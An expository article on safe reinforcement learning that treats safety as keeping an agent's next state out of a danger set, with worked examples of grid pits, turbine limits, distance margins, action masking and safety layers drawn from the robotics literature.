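# Safe reinforcement learning as a constraint on the next state: keeping an agent out of a set of dangerous states

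## What does it mean to require that the next state is not dangerous?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, during both training and deployment. Many of its examples are physical: a robot arm that a single excessive torque can ruin, a drone that must stay within an altitude corridor, and a car that must keep a minimum distance from obstacles at all times.

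In each of these cases, some states are dangerous and the agent must stay out of them. If the designer can predict where an action leads, the agent can check before it acts whether the next state is dangerous. We can introduce the vocabulary with a very small example.

### A robot, a grid and a pit

Suppose a robot moves on a grid four cells wide and three cells high, where each cell is labeled (column, row) and row 1 is at the bottom. The robot starts at (1, 1) and has to reach a goal at (4, 1). A pit occupies (3, 1), on the straight line between them. The pit is shallow enough for the robot to drive in and climb out on the far side, but doing so bends an axle every time.

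The cell that the robot occupies is the state $s$. The actions $a$ are left, right, up and down, and a move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is. After each move the robot receives a reward $r(s, a)$, a single number: 50 for the move that reaches the goal and ends the episode, −1 for every other move. (These conventions stay close to those of Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from DeepMind.) A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state. Running a policy from the start produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

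$$r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2, a_2) + \ldots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the straight route through the pit takes three moves and returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 50 = 38.6. The shortest route around the pit takes five moves and returns about 29.4. The reward function has no term for bent axles, so the policy with the highest return goes through the pit.

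Keeping danger separate from reward avoids two problems with using a large negative reward to keep the agent out of the pit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) described both in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, using the example of a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return there is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate for the same number to also account for an explosion that might kill people. The second problem is that a designer who uses a penalty still doesn't know how probable an accident is.

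The state has to contain everything the next state depends on, a requirement known as the Markov property. Otherwise, a controller may be unable to predict whether the next state will be dangerous. Geibel and Wysotzki encountered this problem with a feed tank whose level had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. If the state includes only the time, the controller cannot detect that the tank is filling up because the outflow has been kept shut. The state also has to include a record of the controller's past actions.

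### The formal statement

The transition function $f$ gives the next state from the present state and the action, $s' = f(s, a)$. On the grid, $f((2,1), \text{right}) = (3,1)$. The danger set $D$ contains the states that the agent must never enter, here just the pit, $D = \{(3,1)\}$. The full problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s_t, a_t) \notin D \;\text{ for every } t \ge 0,$$

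with $a_t = \pi(s_t)$ and $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever is random, which may be no more than the starting state. It applies to the reward only. The constraint sits outside it and binds at every step of every trajectory, so a good average cannot make up for one visit to the pit.

A second way of writing the same problem replaces the set by a number. Let $d(s)$ be a distance to danger, positive outside $D$ and zero or negative inside it. The constraint becomes

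$$d(f(s_t, a_t)) > 0 \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0,$$

or $d(f(s_t, a_t)) \ge m$ for a designer who wants a margin $m > 0$. On a grid, $d$ can be the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the nearest dangerous cell. Leike and colleagues did this in a test where a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and the distance to the nearest water must stay positive.

The condition applies to the next state because that is the earliest state the agent can affect. At time $t$, no choice of action $a_t$ can change whether the current state $s_t$ lies in $D$. A constraint on $s_t$ therefore gives the agent no guidance at time $t$, while a constraint on the next state $f(s_t, a_t)$ rules out the actions that would lead into $D$.

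If the agent starts outside $D$, its whole trajectory stays outside $D$ exactly when every action it takes leads to a state outside $D$. Suppose that $s_0 \notin D$, and that in every state outside $D$ that the agent reaches, the policy picks an action whose successor is also outside $D$. Then whenever $s_t$ is outside $D$, so is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and by induction no state of the trajectory lies in $D$. Conversely, if no state of the trajectory lies in $D$, then every $f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1}$ is outside $D$, so the condition held at each step.

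The proof relies on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that the starting state $s_0$ is outside $D$. The agent's actions do not produce $s_0$, so the next-state condition cannot rule out a dangerous start. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead imposes its constraint on $s_t$ for all $t \ge 0$, which includes $s_0$. The two versions agree exactly when every possible starting state is outside $D$.

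The other assumption is that the policy always has a suitable action to pick. This is true on the pit grid, but the definition of $D$ does not guarantee it in general. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the set of states that satisfy the constraints now and the set of states from which a given policy will keep satisfying them.

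### Allowed actions

The allowed actions in a state are those that pass the test:

$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s) = \{\, a : d(f(s, a)) > 0 \,\}.$$

For the cell to the left of the pit and the cell above it, the list is short enough to write out.

| Cell | left leads to | right leads to | up leads to | down leads to | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1), the pit | (2, 2) | (2, 1), the wall | left, up, down |
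| (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 1), the pit | left, right, up |

In the other eight cells, leaving aside the pit and the goal, all four actions pass, so the condition forbids only two of the ten cells' forty state-action pairs. When dangerous states are few, this formulation typically restricts the policy only next to them. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calls a state safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe, and defines a safe policy by its behaviour in those states alone. For random transitions, it takes the cautious approach of labelling an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step.

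Some researchers skip $f$ and $D$ and start from the permitted actions. *Guardian* (2025) uses an external rule to mark each state-action pair as permissible or not, and a valid policy gives zero probability to the impermissible pairs. Anisimov and colleagues also assume that the labels are given, arguing that engineers can often say which actions are forbidden in which states even when they do not know the dynamics. This is convenient, and on a grid the two approaches are equivalent, but a list of forbidden pairs does not record why each pair is forbidden. When $f$ and $D$ are written down separately, an engineer can check whether a wrong verdict came from a bad prediction or a badly chosen danger set.

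### Where the formulation comes from

Danger sets came into reinforcement learning through work on risk. Risk had mostly meant the variance of the return, or its worst outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, which Geibel published in 2001, instead considered problems with "fatal states" and defined risk as the probability of entering one. In the 2005 paper, Geibel and Wysotzki called them error states and gave a good reason for the new definition of risk. They had found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible need not have a higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible. Variance measures how much outcomes differ, so it can be low for a policy that reliably ends in disaster.

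They thought it impossible in general to avoid error states completely, so they required only that the risk stay below a threshold chosen by the user. If $f$ and the policy are deterministic, the risk from a given starting state is either 0 or 1, so with any threshold below 1 the agent must avoid error states completely. In that sense, the strict requirement is a special case of theirs.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, moved the check earlier, to estimate an action's safety before the agent executes it. They worked on the control of industrial plants, where one bad experiment can wreck the equipment. They called a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. In their test problem, a simplified gas turbine, the reward depends only on the next state, so the threshold defines a set of dangerous states.

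The turbine makes a good second example because its states are not cells. A state consists of a fuel level $p$ and the strength $h$ of a damaging vibration, the "humming". Each action lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05, within limits. The humming then becomes

$$h' = \max\left(2p'h,\; p'/5\right),$$

and the reward is

$$r = 4p'^2 - \left(\frac{h' - p'/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

with anything below −1 fatal. Suppose that the fuel is at 0.6 and the humming at 6.5. Raising the fuel gives a humming of 8.45 and a reward of about −1.08, which is fatal. Keeping it gives 7.8 and −0.92, and lowering it gives 7.15 and −0.77. So "increase" fails the next-state condition, and the other two actions pass. The test has nothing to say about the step after that.

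In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) write the next state as $s' = f(s, a)$ and take a safety reading in $s'$. In one of their examples, a data centre, the temperature that results from choosing $a$ in $s$ is the temperature a sensor reads in $s'$, so a cost attached to the pair $(s, a)$ and a signal attached to the next state are the same quantity. They require each signal to stay at or below a limit $C$ in every state. Subtracting the signal from $C$ gives a distance to danger, except that they accept a reading of exactly $C$, which is dangerous under the strict inequality.

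Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general problem its name, the state-wise constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard package of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The "constrained" version adds costs and, in its usual form, limits their expected total. The state-wise version limits the cost of every single transition:

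$$C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w.$$

Setting $C = -d(s_{t+1})$ and $w = -m$ recovers the next-state condition with margin $m$. The general form is slightly more expressive because the cost may also depend on the action. Zhao and colleagues mention a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A transition cost can forbid letting go otherwise. To express the same rule with a danger set, the designer has to represent the result of letting go in the state, for instance as "glass in free fall".

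A constraint can use a set of unsafe states and still allow some visits to them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The one it labels a state constraint limits only the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, so a positive limit allows some visits. The strict requirement that the next state is not dangerous corresponds to another of the seven, in which the limit holds at every time step with probability one. Recent work such as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adopts this step-by-step version, with deterministic transitions, as the problem to solve.

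### Safety during training and safety after it

Learning produces a sequence of policies, one after each update, and the formula does not specify which of them must satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where only the final policy must meet the condition, from safety during training, where every policy must meet it, including the early ones that still perform poorly.

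In a simulator the weaker demand is often enough, because a simulated robot can fall into a pit ten thousand times without damage. It is not enough on a real machine, where having $f$ and $D$ in advance matters most. Ordinary exploration tries actions at random, so it will sometimes try a fatal one, as Hans and colleagues point out. Penalties do not help at this stage. Dalal and colleagues observe that an agent which learns from penalties has to violate the constraint often enough for the bad experience to spread through its value estimates, so a robot that learns about the pit only through its reward has to fall in before it can learn to avoid it.

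Safety during training therefore requires prior knowledge. Hans and colleagues require that a safe policy exists and that exploration begins in a safe state, and they give the agent a backup policy that leads back to familiar states. In two experiments on the simulated turbine, exploration caused no fatal transitions, and one of the learning methods they ran on the collected data reached the optimal average reward of 1.166 in both. Cautious exploration therefore did not prevent optimal performance, at least in a problem with two state variables.

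Dalal and colleagues obtained their prior knowledge from data by training a model to predict the one-step change in each safety signal. They then placed a safety layer after the policy to correct its actions. They counted no violations in ten runs of each of four simulated tasks, but this count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to train the model. Some of those episodes could end because the agent had crossed a limit. They argue that in a real plant, a conservative backup controller would step in at that point, and the limits would be set low enough to leave it room to act. They concede that keeping the constraint throughout learning may be intractable for an arbitrary problem, because an action can have effects many steps later. Their case relies on physical systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is usually enough.

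Training can also resume after deployment, when the task changes or the owner wants better performance. Anisimov and colleagues studied this case on small grids, including one with holes in the ice, and found that a policy that was safe on its first task could become unsafe on that task while learning a second. A standard technique that discourages changes to important parameters did not reliably prevent this. Their method keeps every update within a region of parameters they certified as safe for the first task. The certificate covers only the policy's preferred action in each state, not the random actions the agent may still try while exploring.

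## How is the distance to danger measured, and what does it add?

An agent can check the next-state condition on the pit grid with a function that returns only whether the next state is in $D$, because the transition function is exact and the robot moves from cell to cell with nothing in between. On a real machine, the prediction is slightly wrong, and the machine passes through many other states between checks. A yes/no label is the same one centimetre from a wall as ten metres from it, so it gives no warning and can't provide a margin.

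Because a distance has a slope, software can compute how it would change if the action were slightly different, and so find corrections that lead away from danger. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, tested how much this matters with a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They used camera images labelled only "spilled" or "not spilled" to train both a classifier, whose output jumps at the boundary, and a function whose output had to change gradually between spilled and safe images. Each became the basis of a safety layer that corrected the arm's actions. Neither version spilled anything in 60 trials, but the arm completed the lift in 80% of trials with the gradual function and 38% with the classifier, and stalled in the rest.

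Results from a simulated car suggest why. The classifier gave all the candidate actions similarly high safety scores, so the safety layer could not rank them until danger was close. The gradual function gave roughly half of them lower scores than the others.

### Signed distance to a set

Write $\text{dist}(s, X)$ for the distance from a state $s$ to the nearest point of a set $X$ (strictly, the infimum of the distances to its points, since a nearest point need not exist). Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the signed distance, which for a danger set $D$ is

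$$d(s) = \text{dist}(s, D) - \text{dist}(s, D^c),$$

where $D^c$ contains everything outside $D$. At most one of the two terms is nonzero. Outside $D$ the result is the distance to the nearest dangerous state, and inside $D$ it is minus the distance to the nearest way out. For a robot that he treats as a point, Derajić measures the signed distance from its position to the obstacles and subtracts a required clearance $r$. For a robot with a body, he takes the smallest signed distance over all points of the body.

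$D$ should be closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, so that the requirements $f(s, a) \notin D$ and $d(f(s, a)) > 0$ are equivalent. If $D$ is closed, every state outside it has a small ball around it that contains no dangerous state, so its distance to $D$ is at least the radius of that ball. The fatal states of the gas turbine from the previous section are those with a reward below −1, and they do not form a closed set. A state with a reward of exactly −1 is not fatal, but there are fatal states arbitrarily close to it, so its distance to $D$ is zero. It therefore meets the first requirement but not the second.

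The remedy is to count the boundary as dangerous. Derajić instead accepts a distance of exactly zero as safe, but his distance already includes a physical safety margin, so at zero the robot has used up the margin without touching anything.

### How fast the distance can change

A margin is useful only if the distance cannot collapse over a tiny change of state. A function $d$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that

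$$|d(s) - d(\tilde{s})| \le K\,\|s - \tilde{s}\| \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and } \tilde{s}.$$

The distance to a set has Lipschitz constant $K = 1$. By the triangle inequality, any dangerous state $z$ satisfies $\|s - z\| \le \|s - \tilde{s}\| + \|\tilde{s} - z\|$, so the distance from $s$ to the nearest danger is at most $\|s - \tilde{s}\|$ more than the distance from $\tilde{s}$. Swapping the two states gives the same bound in the other direction. If one state is inside $D$ and the other outside, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so the bound also holds for the signed distance. A label coded as +1 and −1 has no such constant, because it can jump by 2 over an arbitrarily short step.

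*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022), which measures safety by the distance between vehicles, argues that Lipschitz continuity is a fair assumption because most dependencies in the physical world are continuous enough. For a function that is not an exact distance, someone still has to supply the Lipschitz constant $K$. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) assumes a known upper bound on $K$ and notes that engineers can approximate one from data. If their estimate is too low, every margin they derive from it will be too small.

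### A margin for prediction errors

Suppose that the model predicts $\hat{s}' = f(s, a)$, and the true next state $s'$ differs from the prediction by at most $\varepsilon$. With $K = 1$,

$$d(s') \ge d(\hat{s}') - \varepsilon \ge m - \varepsilon,$$

so if the agent requires $d(\hat{s}') \ge m$ with $m > \varepsilon$, the true next state is outside $D$. For a general Lipschitz constant the margin has to exceed $K\varepsilon$. If the distance itself comes from an instrument or a network with an error of up to $e$, the designer adds $e$ as well.

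### Danger between two checks

Even an exact prediction covers only the moments when the agent checks. A robot can be clear of a table at two consecutive checks and still have hit the corner in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that a controller can satisfy a safety condition at every update and still be unsafe, because the machine keeps moving between updates. According to *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025), the severity of this problem depends on the time between updates, the speed of the system and the steepness of the safety function.

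A margin solves this too. Suppose the path between two consecutive checks has length at most $L$, and $d > L/2$ at both ends. If the path met $D$ at some point $p$, the distance to danger at each end would be at most the length of the path between that end and $p$. Those two lengths add up to at most $L$, but the two distances add up to more than $L$, so the path cannot meet $D$. The bound is tight, because with a distance of exactly $L/2$ at both ends, the robot could drive straight towards an obstacle, touch it halfway through and drive straight back.

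He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded a top speed of 3.1 m/s in *Agile But Safe* with a four-legged robot running among obstacles. If such a robot checked its next state ten times a second, it would cover up to 0.31 m between checks and need a margin of more than 15.5 cm. At fifty checks a second, the margin would only need to exceed 3.1 cm. However, the robot might run faster than its recorded top speed. He and colleagues take 4.5 m/s from the hardware specification as a speed that the robot cannot reach, which raises the margin to 22.5 cm at ten checks a second. If the predicted position may also be wrong by 5 cm, the total rises to 27.5 cm.

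A margin can exclude safe states that the agent needs to reach. On the pit grid, the goal is one step from the pit, so a margin of $m = 2$ would put the goal off limits. Breeden and colleagues use the term "physical margin" for the strip next to the danger set that a controller may have to avoid only because it updates at intervals. In their simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a turning spacecraft, an older condition made some tasks impossible, while the less cautious conditions they derived allowed them. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) also accounts for disturbances and measurement errors. It bounds where the system can go during one interval when the controller has only an estimate of the starting state.

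Some researchers consider safety violations between checks a minor problem at high update rates. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) requires safety only at the checks themselves, and argues that violations between them can be inconsequential or too small to detect. If a robot moves at 3.1 m/s and is outside $D$ at each of a thousand checks a second, it can enter $D$ by at most about 1.5 mm between checks. That is harmless if $D$ is a zone painted on a factory floor, but it may not be for a surgical robot.

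In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, Michaux, Kwon and colleagues (2023) instead train a network to predict the distance between an obstacle and the whole volume that a robot arm sweeps through during a movement. The check then covers the entire movement, so the designer no longer needs the $L/2$ margin, but still needs a margin for the network's error.

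### Which distance?

All of these margins depend on how the designer measures the difference between two states, and metres to the nearest obstacle are often a poor choice. By that measure, a robot parked half a metre from a wall is as far from danger as one at the same spot driving at the wall at 3 m/s. Derajić says that his own geometric constraints leave out how fast the robot moves and how quickly it can brake or turn. Adding speed to the state doesn't help by itself. If $D$ contains every state in which the robot touches the wall, at whatever speed, then the nearest dangerous state has the same speed as the present one, so the distance to $D$ is still just the gap between the robot and the wall.

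One repair is to put the closing speed into the measure. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) does this with a "safety index". With the sign turned round so that positive means safe, it is

$$g^n - g_{\min}^n - \sigma + k\,\dot{g},$$

where $g$ is the gap, $g_{\min}$ the smallest permitted gap, $\dot{g}$ the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it closes), and $n$, $\sigma$ and $k$ are constants that the designer chooses. With $n = 1$, $\sigma = 0$, $g_{\min} = 0.1$ m and $k = 0.2$ s, the parked robot scores 0.4 and the moving one −0.2. The moving robot therefore already counts as being in danger, which means that the designer has enlarged $D$ as well as changed the measure. A large $k$ also makes the index steeper, so the same prediction error calls for a larger margin. The weight $k$ remains a guess about braking,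 which a safety value that looks ahead can replace with a calculation.

The distance also depends on the units, which is easy to overlook. In the turbine, one action changes fuel by 0.05, while the humming can be around 8. Take the state with fuel 0.6 and humming 7.8, which the test in the previous section allowed. In these units, its distance to the fatal set is about 0.016, and the nearest fatal state has almost the same humming and slightly less fuel. If an engineer records fuel in percent instead, the distance becomes about 0.13 and the nearest fatal state has almost the same fuel and more humming, even though the turbine has not changed. A designer therefore has to scale the quantities before combining them, ideally so that an error of one unit is about equally likely in each, and express $\varepsilon$ and $L$ on the same scale.

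### Several dangers at once

Most machines have more than one way to fail. If $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ are the distances to $n$ separate dangers, the combined distance is the smallest of them,

$$d(s) = \min_i d_i(s),$$

which is positive exactly when all of them are. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, combine their constraints in this way. The minimum changes no faster than the fastest-changing of its parts, so the largest of the individual Lipschitz constants serves for all.

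In the main example, a small drone has to overtake another and fly through a gate while staying out of the air that the other drone's propellers push down. The square of the horizontal separation must exceed $0.2\,(1 + h)$, where $h$ is how many metres the overtaking drone is below the other. The minimum separation is thus 45 cm at equal height and 63 cm one metre below. This constraint is in square metres, while the constraints for the gate are in metres. The minimum of the constraints still has the right sign, but a single margin $m$ would mean a different clearance for each danger unless the designer first converts the constraints to a common scale.

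The minimum also has kinks. Where two obstacles are equally near, a tiny movement can switch the nearest one, and the gradient jumps. A smooth substitute is the soft minimum, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as

$$-\frac{1}{\rho} \log \sum_i e^{-\rho\, d_i(s)}.$$

The soft minimum of the distances to $n$ obstacles never exceeds the true minimum, so using it in place of the true minimum is cautious. It falls short by at most $\log n / \rho$. For two obstacles, each 0.5 m away, and $\rho = 10$, it gives 0.43 m.

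### Where the numbers come from

In the simplest case, a sensor measures the dangerous quantity directly, as in the data centre example of Dalal and colleagues. When the obstacles are known, software can compute a map of the distances to them in advance. *Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes such a map for drone racing. Because all the gates have the same shape, one stored map of the distances around a gate works for every gate on the course, with a buffer radius as the margin.

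Distance to a person is harder to measure because a person's shape changes with every movement. Zhang (2022), in *Learning Geometric Constraints for Safe Robot Interactions*, trained a network that takes the pose of a person or a robot as an input and returns the distance to its surface. Earlier learned distance fields were accurate only near the object, so Zhang's network uses its own estimate there and gradually switches to the distance from the object's centre further away. In reinforcement learning, the agent must keep this distance above a chosen safe value.

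The robot in He et al. has no map. A network converts its depth camera images into distances to the nearest obstacle along 11 horizontal directions, spread over the 90 degrees ahead. In a dim corridor, the robot collided once, with objects that the network had not detected, and a safety margin cannot protect against obstacles that are missing from the measurement.

### Softening a collision signal

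He and colleagues also used a measure of danger to decide when a recovery policy should take over from the robot's fast running policy. They trained another network to predict whether the running policy would reach its goal without a collision, and switched to the recovery policy when the prediction was bad. The natural training label, in the sign convention used here, was −1 for a collision and +1 otherwise. In theory, though, the function should be Lipschitz continuous, so they made the change in labels more gradual. Whenever a simulated run ended in a collision, they relabelled its last ten steps as 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and so on down to −1.

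Without this step, the network failed to indicate collisions at the sides of obstacles, and it rated some spots directly in front of an obstacle as safer than their surroundings. The effect on the simulated robot was large:

| System | Collisions | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running policy alone | 21.7% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| With recovery policy, raw label | 14.7% | 81.7% | 3.6% | 2.27 m/s |
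| With recovery policy, softened label | 5.7% | 79.1% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

Softening cut collisions by more than half but did not bring more robots to the goal. Most of the runs that no longer ended in a collision ran out of time. In the experiment with the bag of sweets, the plain classifier was already enough to prevent spills, and the gradual function instead made the arm more successful at its task.

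Nakamura and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect smoothness to matter. They proved that, under certain conditions on the dynamics and the discount factor, the steepness of a safety value is at most proportional to the steepness of the distance it is based on, so a gradual distance is enough for a gradual safety value. They rely on experiments, not this proof, to show that a jump in the distance produces a jump in the value.

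He and colleagues' softened label smoothed the signal, but it also gave negative values to the four steps just before each collision, when the robot had not yet touched anything. This enlarged the danger set, so some of the drop in collisions may come from the earlier warning.

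## How does the condition decide which actions are allowed?

On the pit grid, the agent can use action masking, which means testing all four actions and removing those that fail the next-state condition. Each action requires one prediction and one distance check, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Many policies give a probability to each action instead of picking a single one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

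$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{allowed}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)}$$

for every allowed action, and zero for the rest. Suppose that in cell (2, 1), just left of the pit, the policy gives 0.6 to right, 0.2 to up and 0.1 each to left and down. The mask removes right and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so up now has 0.5 and left and down have 0.25 each.

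Other algorithms learn a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action, an estimate of the return that follows it, and usually take the action with the highest value. The mask then has to apply to learning as well as to the choice of action. After each move, the agent adjusts $Q(s, a)$ towards

$$r(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{allowed}}(s')} Q(s', a').$$

If the maximum ran over all actions, it could select a forbidden one whose estimated value is far too high. The agent never takes that action, so it would never get the experience needed to correct the estimate.

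Masking is harder when the action can take any value in a range, as a steering angle or a thrust can. Krasowski and colleagues tried rescaling the policy's full range to fit the allowed range. If thrust normally runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is allowed, their method halves every proposal. Their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, and it gave mixed results on a simulated drone. Most methods for continuous actions instead let the policy propose any action and then correct it.

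### The safety layer, step by step

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is a simple example of such a correction. With their safety signal written as $c(s)$ and its limit as $C$, the distance to danger is $d(s) = C - c(s)$. They do not predict the whole next state, only the next reading of the signal:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

Here $g(s)$ is a list of sensitivities, one for each component of the action. If the first entry is 0.10, raising the first component of the action by one raises the next reading by 0.10. A neural network computes $g$ from the state, so the sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways, but in any given state the predicted reading is linear in the action.

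To train the network, Dalal and colleagues placed the agent at random positions, let it take random actions, and recorded each state, action and next state. They then chose the network's weights to minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors,

$$\sum \left(c(s') - c(s) - g(s)^\top a\right)^2.$$

The method uses only single steps, so an engineer could train on old operating logs without knowing what policy produced them. A network with one layer of ten hidden neurons was enough for every task. The variety of the data mattered more than the accuracy of the fit. Repeating one random action throughout each episode made the predictions more accurate, but the safety layer performed worse.

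Once the network is trained, the policy proposes an action $\hat{a}$ and the layer looks for the closest action that meets the limit:

$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C.$$

If $\hat{a}$ already meets the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise, the closest allowed action lies on the boundary where the predicted reading is exactly $C$, and the shortest way to that boundary runs along $g$. The answer therefore has the form $a^* = \hat{a} - \lambda g(s)$. Putting this into $c(s) + g(s)^\top a^* = C$ and solving for the multiplier $\lambda$ gives

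$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \hat{a} - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit.

Suppose that the reading is 0.85, the limit is 0.90, $g = (0.10, 0.02)$ and the policy proposes $(1, 0)$. The predicted reading is 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95, which is 0.05 too high. Since $g^\top g = 0.0104$, the multiplier is 0.05 / 0.0104 ≈ 4.81, and the corrected action is

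$$(1, 0) - 4.81 \times (0.10, 0.02) \approx (0.52, -0.10).$$

The new prediction is 0.85 + 0.052 − 0.002 = 0.90. The layer also changed the second component, which the policy had left at zero, because reducing it also lowers the reading. Reducing the first component alone would have required a correction of length 0.50, compared with 0.49 for the combined correction.

The corrected action makes the predicted distance to danger exactly zero, so a designer who wants a margin $m$ must replace $C$ with $C - m$. With $m = 0.01$, the corrected action becomes about (0.42, −0.12).

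When there are several signals, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest one. This is exact if at most one constraint is active, or limiting the action. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for an agent that avoids obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is nearest.

The assumption that at most one constraint is active at a time can fail in a corner. For example, two walls might each have a reading of 0.85 and a limit of 0.90, with sensitivities of (0.10, 0) and (0, 0.10). If the policy proposes the action (1, 1), both predicted readings are 0.95. Both multipliers are 5, and correcting for the first wall gives (0.5, 1), which leaves the second wall's predicted reading at 0.95, still over its limit. Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tests. They suggest treating the smaller of two wall distances as a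 single signal. A general solver for quadratic programs can also handle all the constraints together, but it takes more computation.

Another weakness of the linear model is that it predicts no change in the reading when the action is zero, so doing nothing passes whenever the present reading is within the limit. This is reasonable if the action sets a velocity, but if it sets a force, a spaceship can drift into a wall with its engines off, and no choice of $g$ lets the model predict that drift.

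### Testing the safety layer

Dalal and colleagues tested both kinds of control. In two Ball tasks, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumps every two seconds. The ball must stay inside an interval of length 1 in the one-dimensional task and a cube with sides of length 1 in the three-dimensional task. In two Spaceship tasks, the agent controls thrust and must reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena.

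The layer was set to keep the ball 0.1 away from each boundary and the spaceship 0.05 away from each wall, in a corridor 1 wide. Only crossing the actual boundary counted as a violation, so the ball could overshoot the tighter limit without committing one. This slack gives the agent a few steps to turn around.

With the safety layer, the ten runs of each task had no violations. Dalal and colleagues checked this by running an evaluation episode after every training episode.

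The experiments also included reward shaping, which penalises the agent for coming within a set margin of a boundary. The penalty was 1 point in the Ball tasks and 1,000 in the Spaceship tasks, on the same scale as the original rewards. At each of the six margins tested, from 0.08 to 0.23, a significant share of episodes ended in violations. The best margin differed from task to task, with no clear trend that a designer could use to pick one.

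The layer also helped the agents learn. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. An ordinary agent kept hitting walls, which ended the episode before it could find the single reward. But the comparison favors the layer somewhat. The layer used a model trained on 1,000 random episodes, while the agents with shaped rewards had no such data, and Dalal and colleagues tried only one size of penalty in each domain. The results show that a penalty is hard to tune, but a different penalty might have worked.

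### Projecting, replacing and resampling

The safety layer uses projection, which moves a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one. A safeguard can instead replace the forbidden action with an unrelated one, or get another from the policy.

| Method | What the agent does when its proposal fails | Where the corrected actions end up |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Takes the nearest allowed action | On the edge of the allowed set |
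| Replacement by a fallback | Takes the action of a backup controller | On the backup action |
| Random replacement | Draws an allowed action uniformly at random | Evenly across the allowed set |
| Resampling | Draws from the policy again until a proposal passes | Where the policy already prefers to act within the allowed set |

Resampling gives the same probabilities as a mask without requiring a list of allowed actions, but it can be slow. If the policy gives allowed actions a total probability of 2%, it takes 50 draws on average to find one. Zhao and colleagues describe a version that uses a learned estimate of future danger to accept or reject each draw. They warn that the sampling takes time and may reduce the reward, and they prefer to optimise for an action close to the original.

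Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, random replacement and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Their check was stricter than the next-state condition because it required the next state to lie in a precomputed set where a safe action always exists. None of the safeguarded agents violated the safety limits, whereas unprotected agents still did after their learning had converged.

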